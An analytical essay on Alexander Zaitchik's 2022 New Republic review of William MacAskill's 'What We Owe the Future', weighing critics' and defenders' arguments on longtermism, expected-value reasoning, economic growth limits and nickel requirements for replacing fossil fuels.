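# Alexander Zaitchik's "The Heavy Price of Longtermism" (The New Republic, 2022)

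## The essay, the book it reviews and the other critics of 2022

*The Heavy Price of Longtermism* is an essay by the American journalist Alexander Zaitchik in The New Republic, a left-wing American magazine. It is a hostile review of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. The Independent Media Institute, where Zaitchik was a writing fellow, reposted the opening on 24 October 2022 as *Billionaires' Big Plans for Humanity's Long-Term Future*, so the essay was out by that date.

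Zaitchik argues that longtermists ask people alive today to make sacrifices for people who may never exist. He argues that their programme needs endless economic growth, and that the planet cannot sustain this. He thinks longtermism deserves attention only because it has billionaire supporters, and that it would impose their politics on everyone else.

Zaitchik reviewed the book as a reporter rather than a philosopher. His *Owning the Sun* (2022) is a history of drug monopolies from aspirin to the Covid-19 vaccines, and he had written in The New Republic about how Bill Gates impeded global access to those vaccines. He had also covered Indigenous land conflicts in the Amazon for The Intercept and Foreign Policy, including oil pollution in Peru and mining in Ecuador. Both interests appear in the review. He distrusts rich philanthropists with plans for the world, and he ends with a friend in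 Ecuador who has spent weeks organising protests against new oil and mining projects.

### What MacAskill argues

MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count, there may be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go.

MacAskill argues that future people matter by comparing time with space. He thinks people thousands of years from now matter in the same way as people thousands of miles away. "Distance in time is like distance in space", he writes, in a passage quoted in a summary of *What We Owe the Future* on the EA Forum, his own movement's discussion site. The reviewer for City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone who would ruin an expensive shirt to save a drowning child should also give money to save a starving child abroad. The same reasoning seems to apply to people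 who are distant in time.

The second premise is that future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review for Boston Review, supposes that humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, with only a tenth of today's eight billion people alive at any time. If each life lasts a century, 800 million people will live in each of ten thousand centuries, which makes eight trillion in all, or a thousand for every person now living. MacAskill illustrates the point with rows of small human figures, each representing ten billion people. Ten of them represent everyone who has ever lived. Future people could fill 20,000 pages with these figures, according to Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review for the journal Democracy.

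Most of the book is about the third premise, which is much the hardest to defend. MacAskill sees two ways to help: making sure that civilisation survives, and changing its course so that life is better while it lasts. City Journal's reviewer pictures this as a graph of human well-being over time, where survival makes the line longer, better lives make it higher, and MacAskill wants the largest area underneath. He believes the present generation has unusual power over both. Technology and society are changing very fast, which cannot last long because growth at today's rates would run into physical limits. He writes that moral values are like molten glass that may soon set. A single set of values could then last as long as civilisation does, and he thinks human-level artificial intelligence could bring that about.

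MacAskill decides which changes are worth pursuing by judging the significance, persistence and contingency of the state of affairs an action would produce. Significance is the average value that state of affairs adds while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depends on someone's action, so a change that would have happened anyway counts for little, however large and durable it is. Confucianism, for example, persisted in China for more than a thousand years after the Han dynasty entrenched it. MacAskill's main example of contingency is the abolition of slavery. He argues that economic forces did not make abolition inevitable, and that slavery might have survived much longer without a dedicated campaign.

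The dangers MacAskill takes most seriously are engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence that does not share human aims, and war between great powers. He also worries about stagnation, a long halt in technological and economic progress. A stalled society could remain at a dangerous stage for centuries until some catastrophe destroyed it, and whatever society emerged from the stagnation might have worse values. Zaitchik instead attributes longtermists' worry about stagnation to impatience for a digital civilisation among the stars. Some of them may well feel that impatience, but MacAskill's argument about stagnation does not rest on it.

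The book grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. MacAskill is one of its founders. Its best-known early advice was to give to charities that buy mosquito nets, which save lives cheaply and measurably, and some members took well-paid jobs in finance so they could give more away. The argument for moving from nets to the far future relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Setiya gives the example of a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of early human extinction by one in a million. If eight trillion future lives are at stake, the second option has an expected value of eight million lives, so this reasoning favors it even though the million people die.

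Calculations like this explain why longtermists focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concept in the early 2000s. Effective altruists don't all have to give these calculations the same weight. Setiya himself points out that they need not be utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total well-being they produce, and that they can accept limits on what one may do to some people for the sake of others.

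Much of the quarrel over the book concerns the difference between longtermism, which makes the long-term future *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism, which makes it *the* key priority, ahead of all others. MacAskill draws this distinction in an appendix and defends only the first view in the book, though he had argued for the second in a paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Zaitchik opens with the strong version, writing that longtermism "in its most distilled form" makes humanity's long-term survival and its spread through a supercluster of galaxies one's highest duty. Readers new to the subject therefore start with a more extreme doctrine than the one the book defends. Zaitchik justifies this by alleging that MacAskill kept the strong version out of sight for marketing reasons.

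### The publicity and the reviews

MacAskill's book received unusually heavy publicity for a philosophy book. The blogger Scott Alexander joked in his *Book Review* that if the point of a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". Elon Musk recommended the book to more than 120 million Twitter followers as "a close match for my philosophy" on 2 August 2022, a date the philosopher Alice Crary gives in the notes to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). The New York Times ran an essay adapted from the book on 5 August, The New Yorker then published a long profile, and Time put the movement on its cover. Basic Books published the book on 16 August. There had been 16 podcasts by the end of the month, and MacAskill appeared on The Daily Show in late September.

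The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *What We Owe The Future*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the general public mostly liked the book. The Guardian's reviewer, Oliver Burkeman, was delighted by it. The hostile critics were a varied group and did not all object to the same thing.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, attacked the whole outlook. In *Understanding "longtermism"*, an article for Salon on 20 August, Torres (2022) called it a "quasi-religious worldview" that draws on utilitarian ethics and on transhumanism, the project of re-engineering human beings with technology. Torres worries about what believers might one day excuse, because if the future holds an astronomical amount of value, a tiny improvement in its prospects can outweigh almost any harm done now. In a later article, Torres admitted to knowing of no longtermist who was calling for atrocities.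 Torres's concern is that somebody powerful might take the arithmetic literally. A longtermist who accepts firm limits on harming people has an answer to that concern.

Setiya's objection is narrower and, as philosophy, better. He questions the step from "future people count" to "it would be better if there were more of them". Many people have what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that it is good to make people happy but creating extra happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. MacAskill rejects it. He thinks a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Setiya thinks it natural to find the two almost equally bad. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding something good to the world could fail to improve it. Setiya replies that we can be glad a person exists without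 having thought, before they existed, that the world was worse for lacking them. If he is right, we still owe a habitable planet to whoever comes after us, but the figure of eight trillion no longer settles how much to give up to prevent extinction, and the expected-value sum above loses most of its force.

Barton Swaim, in The Wall Street Journal, found the book full of "highfalutin truisms". Zaitchik, who comes from the other end of American politics, agrees. He cites MacAskill's advice to promote general moral principles such as the Golden Rule, and remarks that banalities stay banal "when you attach enormous strings of zeros to them". Reich and Manuali argue that nearly everyone already accepts that future people matter significantly, so nobody needs a new ethical theory to say so, while few readers will accept the radical claim that the far future outranks everything else. They conclude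 that MacAskill chose the bland version for the sake of the brand, and they ask whether philosophers should be salespeople. Unlike Zaitchik, they credit MacAskill with drawing attention to real dangers.

Other critics asked who gains from longtermism. Dave Karpf's August 2022 blog essay, *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, takes its title from William Gibson's novels, in which survivors use "the Jackpot" to describe the droughts, crop failures and epidemics that killed 80 percent of humanity and left a rich remnant with marvellous technology. Karpf argues that because humanity survives the Jackpot, a longtermist has to consider it less bad than an asteroid strike that kills everyone, and that people rich enough to expect to survive will be comfortable with that view. He sees longtermism as a story that makes technology billionaires' business decisions look historic. In The Washington Post, Christine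 Emba made the related complaint that people who do not yet exist are convenient beneficiaries because they can never object.

Karpf's essay is similar in spirit to Zaitchik's, but the two men differ on the ethics. Karpf would give future people less weight the further away they are in time. Zaitchik does not propose this. He accepts a "self-evident ethical duty to think about future generations" and says that resisting the destruction of the biosphere is a better way to meet it.

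The most useful criticism of the book's practical side came from people who share its premises. Piper agrees with "99%" of the worldview but doubts that MacAskill has any proposal that would matter on the timescales he writes about. She says he shows that some people have changed the course of history but doesn't ask how many tried and failed, or founded institutions that later drifted away from their aims. She also doesn't think abolition can serve as a longtermist success, because it was justified by what it did for people already enslaved and for their children and grandchildren. She would rather concentrate on preventing extinction in the next century, where there are definite things to build, such as better protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases in wastewater. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another insider, had posted a critique on the EA Forum on 1 September. Readers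 there gave it 357 points, compared with 293 for MacAskill's own post on publication day.

Zaitchik criticizes the same weakness. He opens with the old joke that it is tough to make predictions, especially about the future, and complains that MacAskill says too little about moral cluelessness, the longtermists' term for being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. MacAskill does offer rules for acting under uncertainty: do what looks good across many possible futures, keep options open, learn more, and avoid causing harm. City Journal's reviewer, who answers other critics on this point but doesn't mention Zaitchik, adds that poor foresight troubles every moral and political project. But it is a bigger problem for someone trying to steer the values of the distant future, who has to be right about far more than a charity that hands out mosquito nets and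 only has to be right about the next few years. The reviewer's example of an asteroid is stronger, since nobody needs a detailed forecast to know that an impact would be bad for posterity, though it suits Piper's programme better than MacAskill's hopes for moral change.

### What Zaitchik adds

Much of the essay's content was already in circulation by the autumn. Zaitchik quotes Torres on the dangers of longtermism and Crary on effective altruism's comfort with existing institutions. In Salon on 10 September 2022, Torres had also warned about the movement's marketing.

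Zaitchik's main addition is the ecological argument that a programme of unending growth will run into physical limits on minerals, energy and living systems. Other reviewers raised related concerns. Setiya, in a passage that Doug Belshaw quotes in *Population ethics*, is shocked by MacAskill's calm about extreme warming, and Torres (2022) published *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a month after Zaitchik's essay. But Zaitchik criticised growth itself, as Rupert Read and a co-author did the following year in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*.

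Zaitchik is also the only one of these critics to make so much of direct action. MacAskill admires the early abolitionists and keeps an engraving of one of them, the Quaker Benjamin Lay, on his desk. Zaitchik observes that Lay practised "guerrilla theater", and imagines how Lay would have treated a young man who advised him to seek an internship at a think tank instead. He then turns to the suffragettes, whom MacAskill also praises. Emmeline Pankhurst's followers smashed shop windows and, after Parliament rejected a franchise law in 1913, set fires for a year. MacAskill advises readers to choose a career carefully, give to effective organisations, vote, and talk to friends and family about important ideas without alienating them. The contrast is funny, and it is fair because the people who changed the values of their age, in the cases the book celebrates, often behaved in ways its last chapter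 does not suggest.

Zaitchik then overreaches by saying that MacAskill's logic requires him to regard the heirs of the suffragettes, among them Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion, as threats. Nothing in MacAskill's test of significance, persistence and contingency counts against breaking windows. If Pankhurst's campaign won a lasting change that would otherwise have taken decades longer, it passes the test for the same reason that abolition does. MacAskill lists political activism among the things readers can do, and he writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary quotes that line and calls it empty rhetoric, because MacAskill's recommended means is donating to effective non-profits. Zaitchik has found a fault of temperament and tactics, which a longtermist could correct without giving up longtermism.

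### How readers received the essay

The essay seems to have drawn little response. In November 2022, Torres wrote in Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* that Zaitchik "aptly describes" the moderate version of longtermism as a "gateway drug" to the radical one. This was praise from an ally, since Zaitchik had relied on Torres in the essay. Web searches found no reply by an effective altruist that names Zaitchik, though they could easily have missed a forum comment or a social media thread. The EA Forum's page on the book lists dozens of posts, but none has a title that suggests a reply to him. Setiya's review got more attention. MacAskill responded to him on Twitter, and Crary called the review one of the best critiques to date. Crary's own article does not cite Zaitchik's essay in any of its 39 notes.

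Less than three weeks after the Independent Media Institute reposted the essay, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, filed for bankruptcy. The collapse gave critics of longtermism a more urgent subject than a book, which cannot have helped the essay.

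## Does longtermism sacrifice people alive now?

Zaitchik's most serious charge is that longtermists would neglect people who are suffering now for the sake of people who may never exist. He reasons that money and talent are limited, so longtermists cannot spend on the living what they spend on the far future. Since future people could vastly outnumber the living, even a tiny chance of helping them has a higher expected value than any good one could do today. The suffering of people alive today then pales, he writes, "to near-insignificance".

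Longtermists would deny that a living person counts for less than a future one. They count everyone equally, and the interests of future people outweigh those of the living because there are more future people. This doesn't help anyone who has malaria now, but it means the size of the sacrifice depends on how many future people there could be and how much anyone can do for them. People who share all of MacAskill's moral premises can still disagree about both.

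### What the quoted thinkers meant

Zaitchik supports his case with quotations from five thinkers. The quotations are grim when read together, but not all of the thinkers were making recommendations.

In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead wrote that he had come to find it more plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so he argues that a life saved there may do more for later generations through what he calls ripple effects. He was illustrating what would follow if broad improvements, such as better education, turned out to be the best way to help the future. For the same reason, he says he now ranks the suffering of farm animals lower than he used to. Beckstead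 endorses the conclusion tentatively, but he says he has no great confidence in his main thesis, and he sets aside what justice requires and how much the present generation should have to give up. Zaitchik quotes him accurately, including the qualifier "other things being equal".

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom also endorses his arithmetic, though for a limited purpose. He proposes reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". This leaves open how much such a concern should weigh against other duties.

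Philosophers had long assumed that utilitarianism requires the rich to give to the world's poor, and many objected that this was too demanding. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that the theory seems to require spending the money on the long-term future instead. He was describing what the theory implies, and a reader could take that as a reason to reject it. The economist Tyler Cowen's remark about moving resources from the poor to the rich is also about what utilitarianism seems to support, as Zaitchik himself says when introducing it.

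Zaitchik gives no source for Cowen's words or for the phrase he takes from Hilary Greaves. Her phrase may come from a video interview on poverty and extinction that she gave to CEPPA, a centre at the University of St Andrews. Her view is clear enough from her published work. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) wrote that if society adopted their position, "much of what we prioritise in the world today would change".

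### Bostrom's sum

Zaitchik makes a large mistake with the Bostrom quotation. He writes that, given a 1 percent chance of "quadrillions" of future people, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point outweighs a billion lives a hundred billion times over. A quadrillion is 10¹⁵, and the cut in risk is 10⁻²⁰. The sum is therefore:

10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁷

That is one ten-millionth of a life. With a quadrillion people at stake, a longtermist would have to cut the risk by one in ten thousand to match a billion lives, which would be a real achievement.

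Bostrom's own figure was about 10⁵² lives, which assumes that humanity's descendants settle space and that many of them are minds running on computers. With that figure the sum is:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

But a hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, so Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion. A reader noticed this and asked about it in the EA Forum thread *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, where someone replied that it was a "minor factor of ten billion". If a mistake of that size doesn't change the conclusion, it is hard to believe that anyone uses the calculation to make decisions.

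Correcting the numbers doesn't answer Zaitchik's objection, however. Bostrom also gives a cautious estimate that leaves out space settlement and computer minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Almost nobody would let 100 million people die for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

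Critics call this kind of reasoning fanatical. Beckstead defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. A similar problem arises with finite stakes if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because whoever imagines the biggest payoff wins the argument. In *Against longtermism*, Masrani (2020) warned that people could use such reasoning to defund any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers".

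Beckstead saw the difficulty before most critics did. He asks why anyone who accepts speculative calculations about extinction shouldn't go on to pursue even less likely chances of infinite value. He argues that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem obvious, admits that he has no solution, and proposes that we keep using our inconsistent principles "tastefully". This is candid, but it concedes a lot. If taste decides when to stop multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values, a critic can stop before the calculations about extinction and fund mosquito nets instead.

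### The longtermists' replies

Longtermists had answered much of this before Zaitchik wrote, because Torres had made the same case in 2021. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) replied to a short book by Torres and conceded that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit (2021) replied to two later essays. Balwit was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Torres objected in *A harmful idea* that she was defending her boss. That is true, but it doesn't affect whether her arguments are good.

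In reply to Beckstead's remark, Balwit argues that other things are not equal, because donations go much further in poor countries. If saving a life in a rich country costs a hundred times as much, its ripple effects have to be a hundred times as large before it becomes the better use of money. This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists would take from the poor to give to the rich. But it doesn't protect the poor from strong longtermism, because a strong longtermist will fund work to prevent engineered pandemics or make artificial intelligence safe instead of saving either life.

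Belfield's stronger reply is that nobody needs to rely on minute probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as arms control, might reduce it by 1 to 10 percent. If the lower figure means 1 percent of Ord's estimate, the risk falls by one in 600. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves an expected 13 million of the eight billion people now alive, before counting anyone unborn. On these numbers, people alive now would sacrifice hardly anything.

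The answer then depends on Ord's estimate, which is a personal judgement. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, says that Ord "basically just pulled it out of a hat". Torres contrasts it with the futurist Bruce Tonn's estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in tens of millions and one in tens of billions. If the chance were one in ten million, removing the entire danger would save 800 people alive today, on average.

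A high risk of extinction also reduces the other half of the longtermist's sum, the number of future lives at stake. In the series of posts *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad sets out to show how such estimates become inflated, and overlooking this effect is one way. If the risk is one in six in this century and every later one, humanity can expect to last about six more centuries, not ten million. On Bostrom's cautious population figures, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth about 60 lives instead of 100 million.

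To get the huge number back, longtermists have to believe that the danger is temporary, as some do. Beckstead quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that a few centuries of wise conduct would see humanity through "its most dangerous and decisive period". But for humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. The case for sacrificing present people to the far future needs something like this very bold forecast.

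Balwit also points out that much longtermist work helps people now. Preparing for pandemics is the obvious example, and she says many longtermists worried about engineered diseases worked on Covid-19. This weakens Zaitchik's claim that every gain for the future is a loss for the present. But some longtermist spending goes beyond what the benefits to people alive now would justify. A commenter on MacAskill's EA Forum post *'Longtermism'* (2019), who had worked out how to respond to asteroids and comets, explained that concern for people alive now is enough to justify detecting and deflecting asteroids. Valuing hundreds of future generations also justifies storing food and defending against comets, at a cost of many trillions of dollars, and looking further ahead justifies still more. Those extra trillions are the sacrifice Zaitchik has in mind.

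Both Belfield and Balwit insist that a longtermist needn't be a utilitarian. This is true, but it helps less than they suppose. Beckstead's argument uses four assumptions:

- a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one;
- each period adds its value independently of the others;
- it doesn't matter when a period occurs;
- an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Someone can accept all four and still refuse to kill anyone for the sake of future generations, which is enough to answer Torres's fear of atrocities. But Zaitchik mostly fears neglect, and this refusal doesn't address that, because on most such views declining to buy a mosquito net violates nobody's rights.

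In his talk *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen moves further from utilitarianism. He considers the view that adding happy people makes the world no better while adding miserable people makes it worse, and argues that, given an additional assumption, the far future can still be overwhelmingly important. His argument is relevant to anyone drawn to Setiya's position, but it is a poor argument for preventing extinction, because on this view a universe without people is no worse for lacking happy ones.

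Greaves and MacAskill do not assume utilitarianism either. They defend two separate claims: that the best available action is usually among the few that do most for the very long run, and that people ought to choose that action. A non-utilitarian could accept the first claim and reject the second.

In the comments on his 2019 post, MacAskill allows some exceptions to impartiality. A parent may save their own child ahead of two strangers, and someone may spend ten dollars at the cinema even if the money would do more good buying mosquito nets. These exceptions let donors favor their families and themselves, but they don't help a child with malaria in a distant country, who is a stranger to the donor, just like a person born in the year 5000.

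Balwit's remaining defence is that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money should go, not how to divide the world's income. She says the world spent about $200 million a year on their causes, against some $60 billion on ice cream. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether their argument would still hold if the world already spent much more on the future. Balwit's account is a fair description of 2021, and it makes Zaitchik's picture of humanity sacrificed to "space castles" look overdrawn. But an individual donor must still choose between nets and research when giving the next hundred dollars.

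### Did MacAskill hide the strong view?

Zaitchik says that MacAskill wanted strong longtermism "downplayed for marketing reasons" and the moderate version offered as a "gateway drug". The evidence is the 2019 post, in which MacAskill discusses what "longtermism" should mean. When he proposed the term in October 2017, he used it for the view that the most important thing about our actions is how they affect the very long-run future. By July 2019, he wanted to use "longtermism" for the moderate view, "strong longtermism" for the original one, and "very strong longtermism" for the view that the long run is of overwhelming importance.

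His reasons were largely about how people would react. He wrote that the moderate view appeals to the public and to policymakers, while even supporters of the strong view find it unintuitive. He added that successful movements such as environmentalism and feminism call their cause important without calling it the most important. The exceptions he could think of were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate.

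Zaitchik is right that MacAskill considered how longtermism would be received, but wrong that the weaker view was meant as a gateway drug to the strong one. MacAskill argued that longtermists would achieve "most of what we want" if the public thought the long run was one important priority and never went any further. He was also open about the strong view, which he defined in the same public post and named in the title of a paper.

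The book is more open to criticism, because a reader who skips the appendix could miss that its author had argued for something far more demanding. According to Torres, MacAskill had called the strong definition "probably right". Torres also notes that MacAskill's paper with Greaves mentions the possibility of 10⁴⁵ digital people in the Milky Way, while the book does not mention such populations. MacAskill told a questioner on Reddit that he had wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space, which is unconvincing for a 352-page book. Torres guesses that the topic sounded too strange for the public, which seems likely.

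Reich and Manuali's complaint is fairer than Zaitchik's. They say he chose the bland version for the sake of the brand. A commenter on the 2019 post had warned that people might respond to doubts about a contentious project by retreating to the harmless claim that future people matter.

But that statement is not quite as empty as Reich and Manuali suggest. MacAskill wanted his definition to exclude discounting future welfare by about 1.5 percent a year simply because it is later, a practice he attributes to economists. At that rate, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,700 as much as a life today. Another commenter reported meeting many people, some at effective altruist events, who thought future generations had no value.

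### Can anyone steer the far future?

When Zaitchik complains about MacAskill's platitudes, he is also questioning how well longtermists can foresee the future. MacAskill cites Nazism and Stalinism to show how easily moral progress can reverse. Zaitchik asks how longtermists would prevent such a reversal centuries from now, and finds no answer in MacAskill's book. He recommends that MacAskill make more use of the idea of moral cluelessness.

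Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, introduce the idea with a barista who gives you a dollar too little in change. If you push back to the counter, you delay the people in the queue, which slightly alters when some of them conceive children, and so which children they have. After enough generations, almost everybody alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Since there is no reason to expect these people to be better or worse for the world, you may as well ignore them and ask for your dollar. Cases with real considerations on both sides are harder. A mosquito net saves a child whose descendants might enrich their country or strain its land and water, and nobody knows how these effects balance out over 500 years.

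Greaves, who did much to develop the idea of cluelessness, denies that it counts against longtermism in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*. The usual argument is that cluelessness is a problem for everyone. If the distant effects of every action are enormous and unknown, a charity that hands out bed nets can't show that it does good overall either. A longtermist can then recommend whatever has the most foreseeable long-run effects, and preventing extinction is the natural candidate. Beckstead prefers it because it can work without anyone foreseeing what the far future holds.

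He is much less hopeful about deliberately changing history in smaller ways. He says nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The best he can suggest is improving education, science, politics and children's moral upbringing, and trusting that some of the results will last. This is hardly more specific than MacAskill's Golden Rule. Such advice is what honest people give when they don't know what the future will need, though Zaitchik takes it for shallowness. Zaitchik could still ask why anyone needs to appeal to trillions of unborn people to justify improving schools.

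Piper's doubt is more serious than Zaitchik's because it accepts longtermists' ethics. She reports that many effective altruists reject longtermism because they doubt we can do much to steer the future, not because they think future people are worth less. They prefer to help people whose needs they can see. Answering this doubt takes examples of success rather than moral philosophy, and such examples are still scarce. A December 2025 post on the EA Forum was titled "Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?"

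In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter in a 2025 collection, Greaves and Tarsney ask how much the standard argument for longtermism would establish if all its premises were true. On the minimal view, effects on the far future determine what is best in a small set of choices, chiefly about how to use extra money and talent against a few great risks. On the expansive view, there are many ways to improve the far future, and they determine the value of nearly everything we do, even after the world has spent far more on it. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports the minimal view but not, without further argument, the expansive one. Zaitchik's essay attacks the expansive view. Minimal longtermism could still favor giving a grant to pandemic research over malaria treatment, but once those few risks are funded, people alive now have as strong a claim on the remaining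 money as they did before.

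## Economic growth, climate change and nuclear war

Zaitchik also argues that the future longtermists want is physically impossible. He says that extracting the minerals and energy for the endless growth they need would turn the Earth into a "toxic and ultimately uninhabitable landscape" of mines, processing plants and waste pits. He finds it remarkable that none of MacAskill's many researchers seems to have come across the scientific literature on these limits. If he is right, the growth longtermists call for would ruin the future they are trying to protect.

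Zaitchik's two main pieces of evidence are an estimate of the metals needed to replace fossil fuels and what he calls a 2019 open letter signed by 15,000 scientists. He seems to have merged two documents. His quotation about moving away from "GDP growth and the pursuit of affluence" comes from a warning of a climate emergency that the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published in the journal BioScience in late 2019. It had a little over 11,000 signatories, the number that appears in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). The 15,000 had signed an earlier warning from Ripple's group in 2017. The slip hardly matters, since 11,000 scientists is still a lot, but their signatures show support for a recommendation, not that growth is about to hit a physical limit.

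### Does longtermism need endless growth?

Zaitchik corrects MacAskill by saying that growth cannot go on forever, which is one of MacAskill's own premises. MacAskill notes that the world economy now doubles about every 19 years. At that pace it would be seven quadrillion times its present size in a thousand years and 10¹⁵⁸ times in ten thousand, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

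But the two men have different limits in mind, and some are much closer than MacAskill's argument requires. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled every 19 years along with the economy, it would equal all that sunlight in about 250 years, and the waste heat would make the Earth too hot for us well before then. This is not a forecast for GDP, because an economy can grow faster than its energy use. But energy use on Earth could grow at that rate for a few centuries at most, which is short compared with the million years MacAskill's book considers.

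MacAskill's fear that a stalled society would stay in danger for longer doesn't depend on endless growth either. Suppose a civilisation at our stage has a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself each year. Its chance of doing so before it develops the technology that makes it safe is about 10 percent if that takes a century, and 63 percent if it stalls for a thousand years.

According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill expects progress to stall for two reasons. New discoveries get harder to make, and birth rates fall as countries get richer, so there may eventually be too few researchers to keep progress going. He relies here on the Stanford economist Chad Jones, whose model the reviewer calls a dressed-up version of the standard textbook model of growth, with a good deal of known uncertainty. The argument explains why MacAskill worries about underpopulation,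 a worry that Read and his co-author find perverse during a climate crisis.

Zaitchik claims that longtermists would judge even a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be as catastrophic as nuclear war. The claim is roughly fair to Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives it. But it is unfair to MacAskill, whose argument is about societies stuck in a dangerous stage. A society that stays peaceful for hundreds of millions of years has evidently left that stage.

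Zaitchik could have made a better objection. Two of the dangers MacAskill takes most seriously, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence with the wrong aims, come from technological progress. Faster progress brings them sooner, along with whatever might protect us from them. Someone with a post-growth view, who thinks societies should stop pursuing GDP growth to stay within ecological limits, could therefore accept longtermism and argue that slower progress is safer. MacAskill would have to reply that the protection arrives in time, which nobody knows.

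### Is there enough nickel?

Zaitchik's case for a near-term limit to growth depends on the work of Simon Michaux, an expert on mineral processing at the Geological Survey of Finland. In *Assessments of the Physical Requirements to Globally Phase Out Fossil Fuels*, Michaux (2022) estimated what it would take to replace the whole world's fossil fuel system as it stood in 2018, with no growth. Zaitchik wrongly describes this as a study of the minerals needed for "powering growth in a decarbonized Europe". If the metal for that replacement doesn't exist, even a society that gave up growth couldn't switch to clean energy on Michaux's plan. His estimate is therefore an argument against one way of replacing fossil fuels, and it counts against Zaitchik's hopes as much as MacAskill's.

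Michaux estimated what it would take to replace fossil fuels in their current uses. He assumed that the world's 1.4 billion vehicles, which drove almost 16 trillion kilometres in 2018, would run on batteries or hydrogen fuel cells. After adding the electricity needed for power, heating and steel, he calculated that the world would need 36,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of new generation a year, compared with the 26,600 TWh it generated in total in 2018. He then calculated how much metal the batteries, turbines and panels would contain, including 940 million tonnes of nickel. Refining that much nickel at the 2019 rate of 2.35 million tonnes a year would take 400 years, which is Zaitchik's figure.

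About 92 percent of this nickel would go into giant batteries that store four weeks of wind and solar power for periods of bad weather. Without these batteries, the nickel needed falls to 79 million tonnes, or 34 years of output at the 2019 rate. The batteries would hold about 2,000 TWh. (Michaux gives 549 TWh elsewhere in the same slides, but his metal totals only make sense with the larger figure.) World demand for batteries of every kind passed 1.5 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). At that rate, building the storage batteries would take more than 1,300 years.

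Michaux later tried several sizes of store. The table follows the peer-reviewed version, Michaux (2024), *Estimation of the quantity of metals to phase out fossil fuels*, with his figures converted from years of output into tonnes.

| Battery store for wind and solar | Size (TWh) | Nickel for the whole system (million tonnes) | Years of 2019 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 | 92 | 39 |
| 48 hours plus 10 percent | 226 | 173 | 74 |
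| 28 days | 2,878 | 1,251 | 533 |
| 12 weeks | 8,634 | 4,420 | 1,881 |

Whether there is enough nickel depends almost entirely on which row is right. Geologists distinguish reserves, which companies can mine profitably today, from resources, a larger and less certain quantity that they might be able to mine one day. In *Nickel*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Stewart (2026) puts world reserves at more than 140 million tonnes and resources at more than 350 million. Reserves would cover the six-hour store and resources the 48-hour one, but neither would come close to covering 28 days.

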